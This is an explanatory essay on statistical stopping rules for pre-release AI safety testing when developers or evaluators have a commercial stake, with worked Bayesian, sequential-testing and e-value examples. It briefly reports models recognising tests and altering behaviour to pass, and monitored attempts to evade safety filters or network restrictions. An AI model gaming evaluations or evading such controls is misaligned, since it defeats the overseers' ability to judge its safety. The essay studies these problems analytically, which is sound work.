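# Stopping Rules for Safety Testing When the Tester Has a Commercial Stake in Release

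## What has to be decided, and who decides it

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff, and sometimes outsiders, test it for danger. They give it questions and tasks and judge from its behavior whether it is safe to release. The results come in gradually, and no single result settles the question, so after each one somebody has to decide whether to release the model, withhold it, or run another test.

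A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether the tester continues testing or stops and decides. "Run five batches of tests" and "run batches until the budget is gone" are both stopping rules. "Stop when the results look better than they ever will again" is not, because it depends on results nobody has seen yet. Statisticians developed much of the theory for factory inspection and drug trials. In AI, as in drug trials, the person applying the rule often gains from one of the answers, because most testing of a new model happens inside the company that wants to sell it.

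### The tests, and why results arrive in sequence

Some tests measure what a model can do, some look for bad behaviour, and some examine the company's safety procedures, according to NPR's September 2026 survey of the field, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Testers use capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of human control over the model. OpenAI ranks most of these dangers in tiers. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat.

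Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the report it published alongside the release, describes several. One was an automated audit of the model's conduct. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

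Safeguards are the filters and access rules that keep the public away from a dangerous capability. Testers also attack these to see whether they hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. It reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a trick that gets a user past the safeguards) for Fable.

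Test results arrive over time for several reasons. The model is still changing while people test it. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Bad results also prompt repairs. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the release decision. Some tests are also much slower than others. A developer can repeat an automated test cheaply, but an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, needs volunteers and time. OpenAI uses automated tests to flag a possible move into a new tier, then checks the finding with human experts and outside evaluations. A developer therefore has the results of the cheap tests before it has to pay for the expensive ones.

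### Four jobs that one company may hold

The roles in safety testing are running the tests, paying for them, ending them, and deciding on release. The tester is whoever runs the tests and can end them, either the developer's own staff or an outside body. The decision-maker is whoever allows or refuses release, which may be the developer's management, a regulator, or a customer deciding whether to use the model in its business.

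Large developers mostly do these jobs themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in-house. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a framework for catastrophic risks that it rewrote in February 2026, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and send it to the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, which amounts to deciding whether testing can end. They also make the release decision, since they determine what the company will deploy or develop.

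That procedure covers reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, so it does not correspond neatly to individual launches. But *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the same two executives as making Anthropic's go/no-go decisions, which then went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, before the company moved forward. Under the 2026 policy, the board and the trust receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic requires approval from the board and the trust only where "marginal risk" plays a major role, meaning that the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems pose risks anyway.

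OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds an advisory step. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may also request further evaluation, but Leadership again makes the final decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove Leadership's power to override the group. That would help somewhat, but the decision would still rest with OpenAI's own leaders, because they make up the group.

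Google DeepMind also keeps these decisions internal. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), company councils review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. European regulation does not necessarily bring in an outsider either. The European Union's code of practice has signatories assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance across the levels of their own organisation.

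Under a proposed American framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer would decide whether to release it. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, testing could end unfinished and the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to finish on time.

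Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, can end their own tests but cannot make the developer keep testing. Anthropic considers their findings in its launch decisions, while OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. Anthropic reduced management's control in one respect in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

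### Two errors, and the cost of avoiding them

The decision-maker can err by releasing an unsafe model or by withholding a safe one. Releasing an unsafe model can cause severe harm. OpenAI's account of systemic risk includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Withholding a safe model forfeits the good it would have done and the income it would have earned. This error is harder to see, because nobody can point to the people the model would have helped.

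Developers already accept more of one error to reduce the other on a small scale. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests, because it wanted a wider safety margin against cyberattacks. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. These choices are sensible but fairly inexpensive, since adding filters to a product costs a company much less than having no product to sell.

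More testing can reduce both errors, but it takes money and computing and delays release. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as resource-intensive. Anthropic may skip uplift trials and similar high-effort work for some models that do not advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is reasonable, since a test that could not change any decision is not worth running. But the company itself estimates how likely the results are to change its assessment, and it does so before seeing them.

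The harm from delay is harder to judge, because rushing can also spoil the tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It argued that the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI instead responded to time pressure by building automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent improvements to its models. It kept slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

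### What testers stand to gain

A commercial stake is a gain that the tester gets from release, or from the developer's goodwill, whether or not the model is safe. A developer that releases a dangerous model may also lose customers and end up in court, and an evaluator that passes one may lose its reputation. Because these losses depend on whether the model is safe, they give the tester a reason to get the answer right, which a commercial stake does not.

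A developer's most obvious stake in release is revenue, since an unreleased model has no customers. Anthropic concedes that work on its safety goals can conflict with its short-term commercial and competitive aims. Developers also face pressure from competitors. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Launch schedules add pressure too, because once a company has planned around a date, every further week of testing counts as a delay. Outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR.

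Evaluators may have fees or other business with the developer at stake. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. An evaluator that takes no fees can still need access to the next model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their computing. It has disclosed that this computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. The disclosure doesn't show that METR has softened any finding. Concern for reputation can make an evaluator stricter, because the public wants strictness, or more lenient, because a developer choosing whom to admit may prefer an evaluator that causes little trouble.

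### Odds and evidence

We can see more easily how a commercial stake affects a stopping rule if we measure how much evidence has come in. That measure starts with the prior, the probability that the model is safe before the next test result arrives. The posterior is the probability after that result, and it becomes the prior for the following one.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of safety are the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of seeing that result from a safe model, divided by the probability of seeing it from an unsafe one. Bayes' rule connects the three:

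posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of safety, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the test looked. Evaluators worry, as NPR reported, about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it, because if unsafe models pass almost as often as safe ones, a pass is almost no evidence of safety. The ratio also explains why OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. A successful attempt shows that the model has the capability, but a failed one may only mean that the tester needed a better method.

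Developers do revise their beliefs about risk, but they usually express the revisions in words rather than numbers. In July 2026 Anthropic rated its overall alignment risk, the danger from models acting against human intentions, as very low. In September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody outside the company can tell from the two phrases how far the odds moved. This example illustrates why Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

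### A worked example

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds of safety start at 1 to 1. The tester runs tests in batches, and each batch comes out good or bad. A safe model gives a good result with probability 2/3, and an unsafe model gives one with probability 1/3. A good result therefore has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and doubles the odds of safety. A bad result has a ratio of (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 and halves them.

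Because a good batch and a bad batch cancel, only the lead matters, meaning the number of good batches minus the number of bad ones. After g good batches and b bad ones,

odds of safety = 2^(g − b)

Five good batches and two bad ones leave the tester exactly where three good ones and no bad ones would.

Now for the payoffs. Releasing a safe model is worth 60. Releasing an unsafe one costs 480. Withholding the model is worth 0, and each batch of tests costs 1. These figures cover everyone whom the decision affects, and no private gain to the tester enters them yet. If p is the probability that the model is safe, the expected value of releasing it, leaving aside what the tests have already cost, is

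60p − 480(1 − p) = 540p − 480

This equals zero when p = 8/9, or odds of 8 to 1. A quicker way to find the break-even odds is to divide the loss from a bad release by the gain from a good one, which gives 480/60 = 8. Since 2^3 = 8, release breaks even at a lead of three good batches.

| Lead in good batches | Odds of safety | Probability that the model is safe | Expected value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
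| −1 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | −300 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | −210 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | −120 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | −48 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 0 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | +28.2 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | +43.6 |

With these payoffs, releasing a model that has an 80% chance of being safe carries an expected loss of 48. Release breaks even when that chance is eight in nine, and one in nine models released at that point would still be unsafe.

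The numbers are invented, and the set-up is easier than real testing. In practice, safety comes in degrees, developers repair models between tests, and two batches may miss the same problems. The number of batches needed also depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose that unsafe models learned to recognise some of the tests and passed half of the batches instead of a third. A good result would then have a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and the tester would need eight good batches in a row, instead of three, to reach odds of at least 8 to 1.

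Break-even odds compare releasing the model with withholding it, but the tester can also run another batch, which costs 1. At a lead of three, releasing and withholding both have an expected value of zero.

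## When a tester with no stake would stop

A tester with a lead of three should run another batch. The batch has a 17/27 (63%) chance of a good result, which would raise the lead to four and make release worth 28.2. If the result is bad, the tester can withhold the model and lose only the cost of the batch. The batch is therefore worth about 17.8 and costs 1.

A tester with no stake uses the example's payoffs unchanged, since they cover everyone the decision affects. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, use the same benchmark for drug approval. They imagine a planner who pays for the research, makes the decision, and adds up the payoffs of the drug company and the approving authority.

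Abraham Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a rule for accumulating cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The tester stops and releases the model if the probability that it is safe rises to the release threshold, and stops and abandons release if that probability falls to a much lower give-up point. Between the two, the tester keeps testing.

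### What one more batch is worth

Another batch is worth running only if it, together with any batches that might follow, could change the decision. A tester who considered only the next batch would never test the model in the example. The lead starts at zero, where the right decision would be to withhold if testing ended there, and one good batch would raise it to one, where the right decision would still be to withhold.

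The mistake is to treat the next batch as the last. A good first batch makes a second one more worthwhile, and several together can carry the lead past three. So the tester has to compare stopping now with running one more batch *and then playing optimally*. If V(k) is the value of being at a lead of k, leaving aside batches already paid for, then V(k) is the largest of three numbers:

- withholding: 0
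- releasing: 540p − 480, where p is the probability of safety at that lead
- testing on: −1 + P(good) × V(k + 1) + P(bad) × V(k − 1)

Economists call this a Bellman equation. The unknown V appears on both sides, but we can solve for it by trying pairs of bounds. The best pair is a lead of seven and a deficit of three. Here are the values at some leads.

| Lead | Odds of safety | Value of stopping now | Value of one more batch, then optimal play | Best choice |
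|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 to 8 | 0 | −0.68 | Withhold |
| −2 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0.85 | Test |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 11.60 | Test |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0 | 37.20 | Test |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 28.24 | 43.29 | Test |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 51.69 | 52.22 | Test |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 55.81 | 54.99 | Release |

At a lead of six, the next batch is worth 1.53 before its cost, because a bad result might be the first of several. At a lead of seven, it is worth only 0.18, so the tester stops. A batch is worth 1.85 at a deficit of two and 0.32 at a deficit of three.

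There are exactly two bounds, and the tester continues at every lead between them and stops at every other lead. Any plan for further testing has one expected value if the model is safe and another if it is unsafe. Its overall value is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of safety, so it plots as a straight line against that probability. The best plan at each probability lies on the upper edge of all these lines, and that edge curves upwards. The value of releasing at once is also a straight line. When the model is certainly safe, testing further is worth 1 less than releasing, because the batch costs 1 and gives no new information. The edge therefore starts below the release line, and because it curves upwards, it can cross that line only once as the probability of safety falls. That crossing is the release threshold. The same reasoning, starting from certainty that the model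 is unsafe, gives the give-up point.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, a lecture in computational economics, proves the result this way, with losses in place of gains. It also shows that the rule is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester multiplies the results' likelihood ratios and stops when the product reaches a fixed upper or lower bound. The odds in the example start at 1 to 1, so the bounds are 128 and 1/8. The bounds stay the same however many batches the tester has run, whereas a conventional significance test needs a correction for repeated looks. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

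### Solving the example

To check a pair of bounds, we need to know how often the lead reaches the upper bound first and how many batches that takes. Probability theorists have solved this problem for a gambler who bets one dollar at a time until he reaches a target or goes broke. The lead corresponds to the gambler's money, the release threshold to his target, and the give-up point to going broke.

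Suppose the tester releases at a lead of a and gives up at a deficit of b. Let r be the probability of a bad batch divided by the probability of a good one, which is 1/2 for a safe model and 2 for an unsafe one. Columbia University's *Gambler’s Ruin Problem* derives the chance of reaching the upper bound first:

P(release) = (1 − r^b) / (1 − r^(a + b))

The derivation starts with the first batch, which moves the lead one step up if the result is good and one step down if it is bad. The chance of release at any lead is therefore the average of the chances one step up and one step down, weighted by the probabilities of a good and a bad result. This means that each step up adds r times as much to the chance of release as the step before it, and summing these increases gives the formula.

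With a = 7 and b = 3, the tester releases a safe model with probability (1 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/1024) = 87.6%. It releases an unsafe model with probability (2^3 − 1)/(2^10 − 1) = 7/1023, or 0.68%.

The expected number of batches comes from a formula that *First Step Analysis* (Ma, 2026) derives in the same way. It amounts to dividing the average lead at which testing ends by the average change in the lead per batch. For a safe model, testing ends at an average lead of 7 × 0.876 − 3 × 0.124 = 5.76, and the lead grows by an average of 1/3 per batch, so testing takes 17.3 batches on average. An unsafe model takes 8.8 on average. Half the models are safe, so the overall average is 13.0.

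The expected value of the rule is then

½ × 60 × 0.8759 − ½ × 480 × 0.0068 − 13.0 = 11.6

Other bounds do worse.

| Release at a lead of | Give up at a deficit of | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Average batches | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 88.9% | 11.11% | 7.0 | −7.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 87.6% | 0.68% | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 87.5% | 0.09% | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 6 | 98.4% | 0.77% | 19.0 | 8.6 |

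The tester in the first row releases at the break-even point, where release is worth exactly nothing, so the batches leave this tester 7 worse off than withholding the model untested. The tester in the third row is too careful. Waiting for a lead of ten takes four more batches on average, and those batches reduce expected harm by only about 1.4. The tester in the last row is too reluctant to give up. This keeps many safe models from being abandoned, but it takes six more batches, and those models are not worth that much testing.

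However, small errors in the threshold lower the expected value only slightly. Releasing at six instead of seven lowers it by 0.2, and releasing at eight lowers it by 0.5, so the threshold only needs to be approximately right.

The 0.68% is the share of unsafe models that the tester releases. Among released models, 1 in 129, or 0.78%, is unsafe. The two figures are close here only because half of the tested models were safe and the tester releases most of those.

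Being able to stop early is worth a lot. Suppose the tester had to choose the number of batches beforehand and run all of them before deciding whether to release the model. The best such plan would be to run 14 batches and release the model if nine or more were good. That plan is worth 2.5, compared with 11.6 for Wald's rule, although the two use a similar number of batches on average. A fixed plan runs as many batches on a model that fails the first five as on one whose results stay close.

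### Why the release threshold is so far above break-even

In the example, the break-even point is 8 to 1 and the release threshold is 128 to 1, a big gap for a tester who is only adding up costs and benefits. Extra caution about harm does not explain the gap, because the 480 already includes all the harm.

The gap exists because the tester has a third option besides releasing and withholding, which is to keep testing. At break-even, release is worth 0 and further testing is worth 37.2. A tester who releases there gives up the chance to find out that the model is unsafe. Henry and Ottaviani call the break-even belief the "myopic cutoff", since it is the right standard only for someone who must decide immediately. They point out that approval at that cutoff has an expected value of zero, so delaying it loses nothing. The tester in the example still pays 1 for the batch, but that is very little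 compared with a possible loss of 480.

"The expected benefits of release exceed the expected harms" is therefore a poor reason to stop testing. It is true at a lead of four, where 1 model in 17 is unsafe and further testing would still add 15 to the expected value. The tester also has to show that the next batches would lower the expected value.

Assuming that release is irreversible and that nobody learns anything afterwards widens the gap. A developer that runs a model on its own computers, however, can watch how people use it and switch it off. If switching it off prevents most of the harm, the 480 shrinks and the threshold falls with it.

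### What moves the bounds

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, gave explicit solutions for problems like the one in the example, with two actions, random sampling and a constant cost per observation. Re-solving the example with one input changed at a time gives the following bounds.

| Change | Release at odds of | Give up at odds of | Unsafe models released | Safe models withheld | Average batches |
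|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 0.68% | 12.4% | 13.0 |
| Harm doubles to 960 | 256 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 0.34% | 12.5% | 14.4 |
| Harm rises tenfold to 4,800 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.07% | 25.0% | 13.5 |
| A batch costs 2 | 64 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.79% | 49.6% | 5.2 |
| A batch costs 0.5 | 256 to 1 | 1 to 16 | 0.37% | 6.2% | 16.8 |
| Each batch delays release, shrinking later payoffs by 2% | 64 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1.18% | 24.7% | 8.9 |
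| Better tests: safe models pass 80% of batches, unsafe ones 20% | 256 to 1 | 1 to 64 | 0.38% | 1.6% | 5.7 |

**Harm.** Making the harm ten times greater raises the release threshold by only three good batches, because each good batch doubles the odds. It also makes the tester give up sooner, since a model that needs more good batches is less worth testing. QuantEcon finds the same pattern in an example where doubling the loss from wrongly accepting one hypothesis raises the probability needed to accept it from 79% to 90%, and also makes the decision-maker accept the other hypothesis on weaker evidence.

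**The cost of a batch.** More expensive tests bring the two bounds closer together. In the example, doubling the cost raises the share of safe models the tester abandons from an eighth to a half, but barely changes the share of unsafe models released. A tester with no stake mostly responds to expensive testing by giving up earlier. If a batch cost more than about 2.6, this tester would withhold the model without testing it. So a developer that stops because testing is too expensive still needs a separate reason to release the model.

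**Delay.** Unlike the price of a batch, the loss from delay depends on the value of what is being delayed. Henry and Ottaviani model this loss by discounting later payoffs, and note that slow approval of a promising drug harms patients. In the example, a 2% discount reduces the payoff by about 1 per batch near the release threshold, where release is worth more than 50, and by almost nothing near the give-up point. Delay is therefore a better argument for releasing early than the price of a batch. Here it lowers the required odds from 128:1 to 64:1, which is still eight times the break-even odds.

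**Test quality.** Better tests make the tester stricter about release and more reluctant to give up on a model, but testing still finishes sooner overall. Worse tests can make testing pointless. In the earlier example, unsafe models recognise some of the tests and pass half of the batches. If a batch still costs 1, no stopping rule recovers the cost of testing, and the best choice is to withhold the model untested. Many people would find that hard to accept if the developer could point to a long list of passed tests.

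### What the model leaves out

**Unknown harms.** Nobody knows that the harm from an unsafe release is 480. If the tests reveal nothing about the size of the harm, a tester who cares about expected value can use the average harm, but that average may depend mostly on the worst case. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the harm is 480 and a 10% chance that it is a hundred times as large. The average is then 5,232, and the tester should wait for a lead of ten. Whether the small probability is 10% or 1% matters more than any possible test result, and the tester has to settle it by judgement.

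The example treats batches as independent once we know whether the model is safe. I think this is its most dangerous simplification, because real batches often come from the same team using the same methods. Suppose 5% of unsafe models have a flaw that none of the batches can detect, so these models pass as often as safe ones do. A tester who didn't know this and used the same bounds would release 5.0% of unsafe models instead of 0.7%. At a lead of seven, the true odds of safety would be about 17 to 1, and the procedure's expected value would fall from 11.6 to about 1.0.

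More batches of the same tests can't solve this. Safe models outnumber the undetectable unsafe ones by 20 to 1 at the start, and these tests can't tell the two apart, so the odds that a model is safe never rise above 20 to 1. If the undetectable share were 12.5%, the ceiling would be 8 to 1 and release would never be worth the risk. The tester needs a different kind of test, and should be willing to spend far more on it than on another batch of the same tests.

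**Harm done during testing.** Testing may itself be dangerous if an unsafe model can affect anything outside the test. If the loss from each batch is therefore 5 when the model is unsafe and 1 when it is safe, the best bounds are a lead of six and a deficit of one. The tester gives up much sooner because a model with bad results is more likely to do damage in the next batch.

**A model that changes between tests.** Tests run before a repair measured a different model. Suppose the lead has reached seven and the developer makes a final change that has a 1% chance of making a safe model unsafe. The odds fall from 128 to 1 to about 56 to 1, which cancels more than one good batch, so the tester should resume testing. More evidence about the old model can't raise the odds enough, because even if that model was certainly safe, the odds for the new one would be 99 to 1, still below the threshold.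 Repairs can also make unsafe models safe, but the tester needs new results to know whether they have.

**Degrees of safety.** A tester might want to know whether the rate of some dangerous behaviour is above or below a limit, without knowing the exact rate in either case. *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) notes that explicit solutions to problems of this kind are rare. Much of the research instead covers the limit as the cost of an observation approaches zero, which is not much help to a tester whose next test is an expensive human trial.

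**Deadlines.** Wald's bounds stay fixed because the tester can always run another batch. With a deadline, they move towards the break-even point as time runs out. When only one batch remains, it is worth running only at a lead of three. At a lead of four, a tester with no time left should release the model, but would have continued testing if there had been more time. In that case the deadline has lowered the release threshold from 128:1 to 16:1, so whoever sets the deadline strongly influences how safe a released model is likely to be.

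## Controlling errors when results are checked as they arrive

A tester who uses Wald's rule needs a prior probability that the model is safe and a measure of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Many testers have neither, or would rather not defend them in public, and can run a significance test instead. The tester assumes the model is unsafe, calculates how often an unsafe model would do at least as well as this one did (the p-value), and declares the model safe if the p-value is below 5%. This test clears at most 5% of unsafe models, and the tester doesn't need to know how common they are.

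The 5% error rate holds only if the tester looks at the results once, at a point chosen beforehand. If the tester finds the result disappointing, runs more tests and looks again, the real error rate rises above 5%. This practice is called optional stopping.

### How the error grows with each look

The unsafe model in the running example passes a third of its batches. The tester checks the results after 5, 10 and 15 batches, applying a 5% test each time. To be cleared, the model must pass at least four of the first five batches, seven of the first ten, or nine of all fifteen. The chance of this is 4.5% at the first check, 2.0% at the second and 3.1% at the third, so each check on its own is within the limit. But a tester who stops at the first success clears 6.9% of such models, because a model that fails one check can still be cleared at a later one, and a cleared model is not checked again.

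In 1969, the statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how often repeated testing produces a false positive. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures for trials that compare two equally good treatments on matched pairs of patients. The experimenter tests for a difference at the 5% level after every pair and stops if the result is significant.

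| Number of tests | Chance of a false finding, yes-or-no outcomes | Chance of a false finding, outcomes measured on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The error grows more slowly with yes-or-no outcomes because a small number of them can produce only a few different results. The first five pairs will all favour the same treatment by chance one time in sixteen, which isn't rare enough to count as significant, so these early looks don't add to the error.

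The chance of a false positive grows more slowly with each further check, but it never stops growing. If the two treatments are equal, an experimenter who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result, at 5% or any other level. In the same way, a model exactly at the limit of acceptable danger will eventually pass if the tester keeps running tests. A model far beyond the limit is less likely to pass, because its bad results accumulate faster than luck can offset them. Optional stopping is therefore most harmful in borderline cases, where a tester is also most likely to want a few more runs.

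Ludbrook described laboratory scientists who often guessed how many experiments they needed, found that the results were "not quite 'significant'", and did a few more until they were. When he chastised them, they were surprised. AI testing looks more like this laboratory work than like a clinical trial, because a tester can run an automated test another thousand times without recruiting patients or consulting an ethics committee, and without anyone outside the team knowing that the tester looked at the first thousand results.

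### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Using a stricter significance threshold at each look can control the error rate. In a two-page note for doctors, McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note with making the problem understandable to non-statisticians.

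Dividing 5% by the number of looks would give a threshold of 0.5% for each look, which is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data. A result that is misleading at the ninth look was probably also misleading at the eighth.

Stuart Pocock turned the constant threshold into a standard design in 1977. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts extremely strict and relaxes as the data accumulate. Both designs keep the overall error rate at 5%. Here is what each requires in a trial with five equally spaced looks.

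| Look | p-value needed to stop, Pocock | p-value needed to stop, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

The designs differ in how much of the 5% error allowance the early looks use up. Under Pocock's boundary, a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 3% fails, although the same data would have passed if nobody had looked earlier. Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary it passes, because the early looks use very little of the allowance, but stopping at the first look is nearly impossible. According to Gluud and Thorlund, most trial statisticians favoured conservative boundaries of this kind by the late 1990s or early 2000s. The case for these boundaries is even stronger when the tester has other reasons to want to finish early.

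Either way, the tester must say in advance how many looks there will be. Gordon Lan and David DeMets loosened this requirement in 1983. In their method, the experimenter decides beforehand how fast to use up the 5% as data come in, and can choose the dates of the looks later. The experimenter still needs to know roughly how much data the trial will collect in total, because the whole 5% will have been used up once the planned data are in.

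A drug company can usually answer that question, but an AI developer often can't, because the launch date moves, a bad result leads to a repair and a new round of tests, or somebody thinks of a better test halfway through. A tester in this position needs a measure of evidence that remains valid without a plan for when or how often to check the results.

### Betting against the hypothesis

An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose a tester starts with one dollar and bets on each run against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. The odds are set so that, if the hypothesis is true, the tester will at best break even on average. Each result multiplies the tester's money by a factor, and the e-value is the number of dollars the tester has now. Formally, if the hypothesis is true, each factor must have an expected value of at most 1, whatever the earlier results were.

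The guarantee follows from the fact that nobody can expect to profit from bets like these. Suppose the tester plans to walk away on reaching $20. If the hypothesis is true, the tester's average final wealth can't exceed the $1 at the start. If the tester reached $20 more than one time in twenty, the average would exceed $1. In general,

P(the e-value ever reaches k, if the hypothesis is true) ≤ 1/k

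The tester may look after every run, stop at any time, or go on for a year longer than planned, and the chance of ever reaching $20 against a true hypothesis is still at most 5%. For likelihood ratios, the most common e-values, *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2018) traces this bound to a 1970 paper by Herbert Robbins.

In the running example, the odds of safety are an e-value. For an unsafe model, the average factor is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1, so the bet is fair. An unsafe model therefore has at most a 1 in 128 chance (0.78%) of ever reaching a lead of seven. The tester with no stake released slightly fewer unsafe models, 0.68%, because testing ended at the give-up point for some that might still have reached that lead.

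Now consider a more realistic claim. A developer wants to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, and believes that the true rate is about 0.1%. The hypothesis to bet against is that the failure rate is 1% or more. The factors are again likelihood ratios:

- a pass multiplies the evidence by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091
- a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average factor is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. At any higher rate it is below 1, so the bet is valid for the whole hypothesis that the rate is 1% or more. Each pass adds about 0.9% to the money and each failure takes away 90% of it, which suits a test of the claim that failures are rare.

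| Failures so far | Passes needed to reach 20 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 332 |
| 1 | 586 | 587 |
| 2 | 840 | 842 |

A tester who commits to checking the results once needs 299 runs without a failure, by the standard bound for tests with no failures. Being able to check at any time takes 33 more runs, or 11%, if no run fails.

That is a small drawback compared with the fixed plan's. A model that fails once in a thousand runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299, and the tester with the fixed plan must then report that the model did not pass. The tester will be strongly tempted to fix something trivial and start counting again. But if the tester keeps starting over, even a model that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. The tester using the e-value doesn't need to start over. Each failure adds 254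 to the number of passes required, and a model with a failure rate of 0.1% will eventually pass the test, after about 445 runs on average.

The 0.1% figure was the developer's guess, and a bad guess means more runs but doesn't affect the guarantee. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%. The claim is still true, but the money tends to shrink, because this bet loses in the long run for any model that fails more than about 0.39% of the time. The tester could have bet on 0.5% instead, which would lose much less money on each failure but require 595 clean runs. The tester may also change the bet along the way, as long as they choose each bet before its result comes in.

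Requiring evidence of 20 to pass a model limits the share of unsafe models that pass to 5%, but the share of passing models that are unsafe also depends on how many of the tested models are unsafe. If one model in ten is safe, and all of the safe models and 5% of the unsafe ones pass, then 31% of the models that pass are unsafe.

The threshold of 20 also doesn't reflect the harm at stake, because it is 1 divided by 5%, and the 5% is a convention. A tester in the running example who released at 20 would stop at a lead of five, since a lead of four gives only 16. The tester would then release 2.7% of unsafe models instead of 0.7%, and the expected value of the procedure would fall from 11.6 to 9.6. Anyone who builds an approval scheme on e-values, as some economists propose, still has to choose the threshold by weighing the harm.

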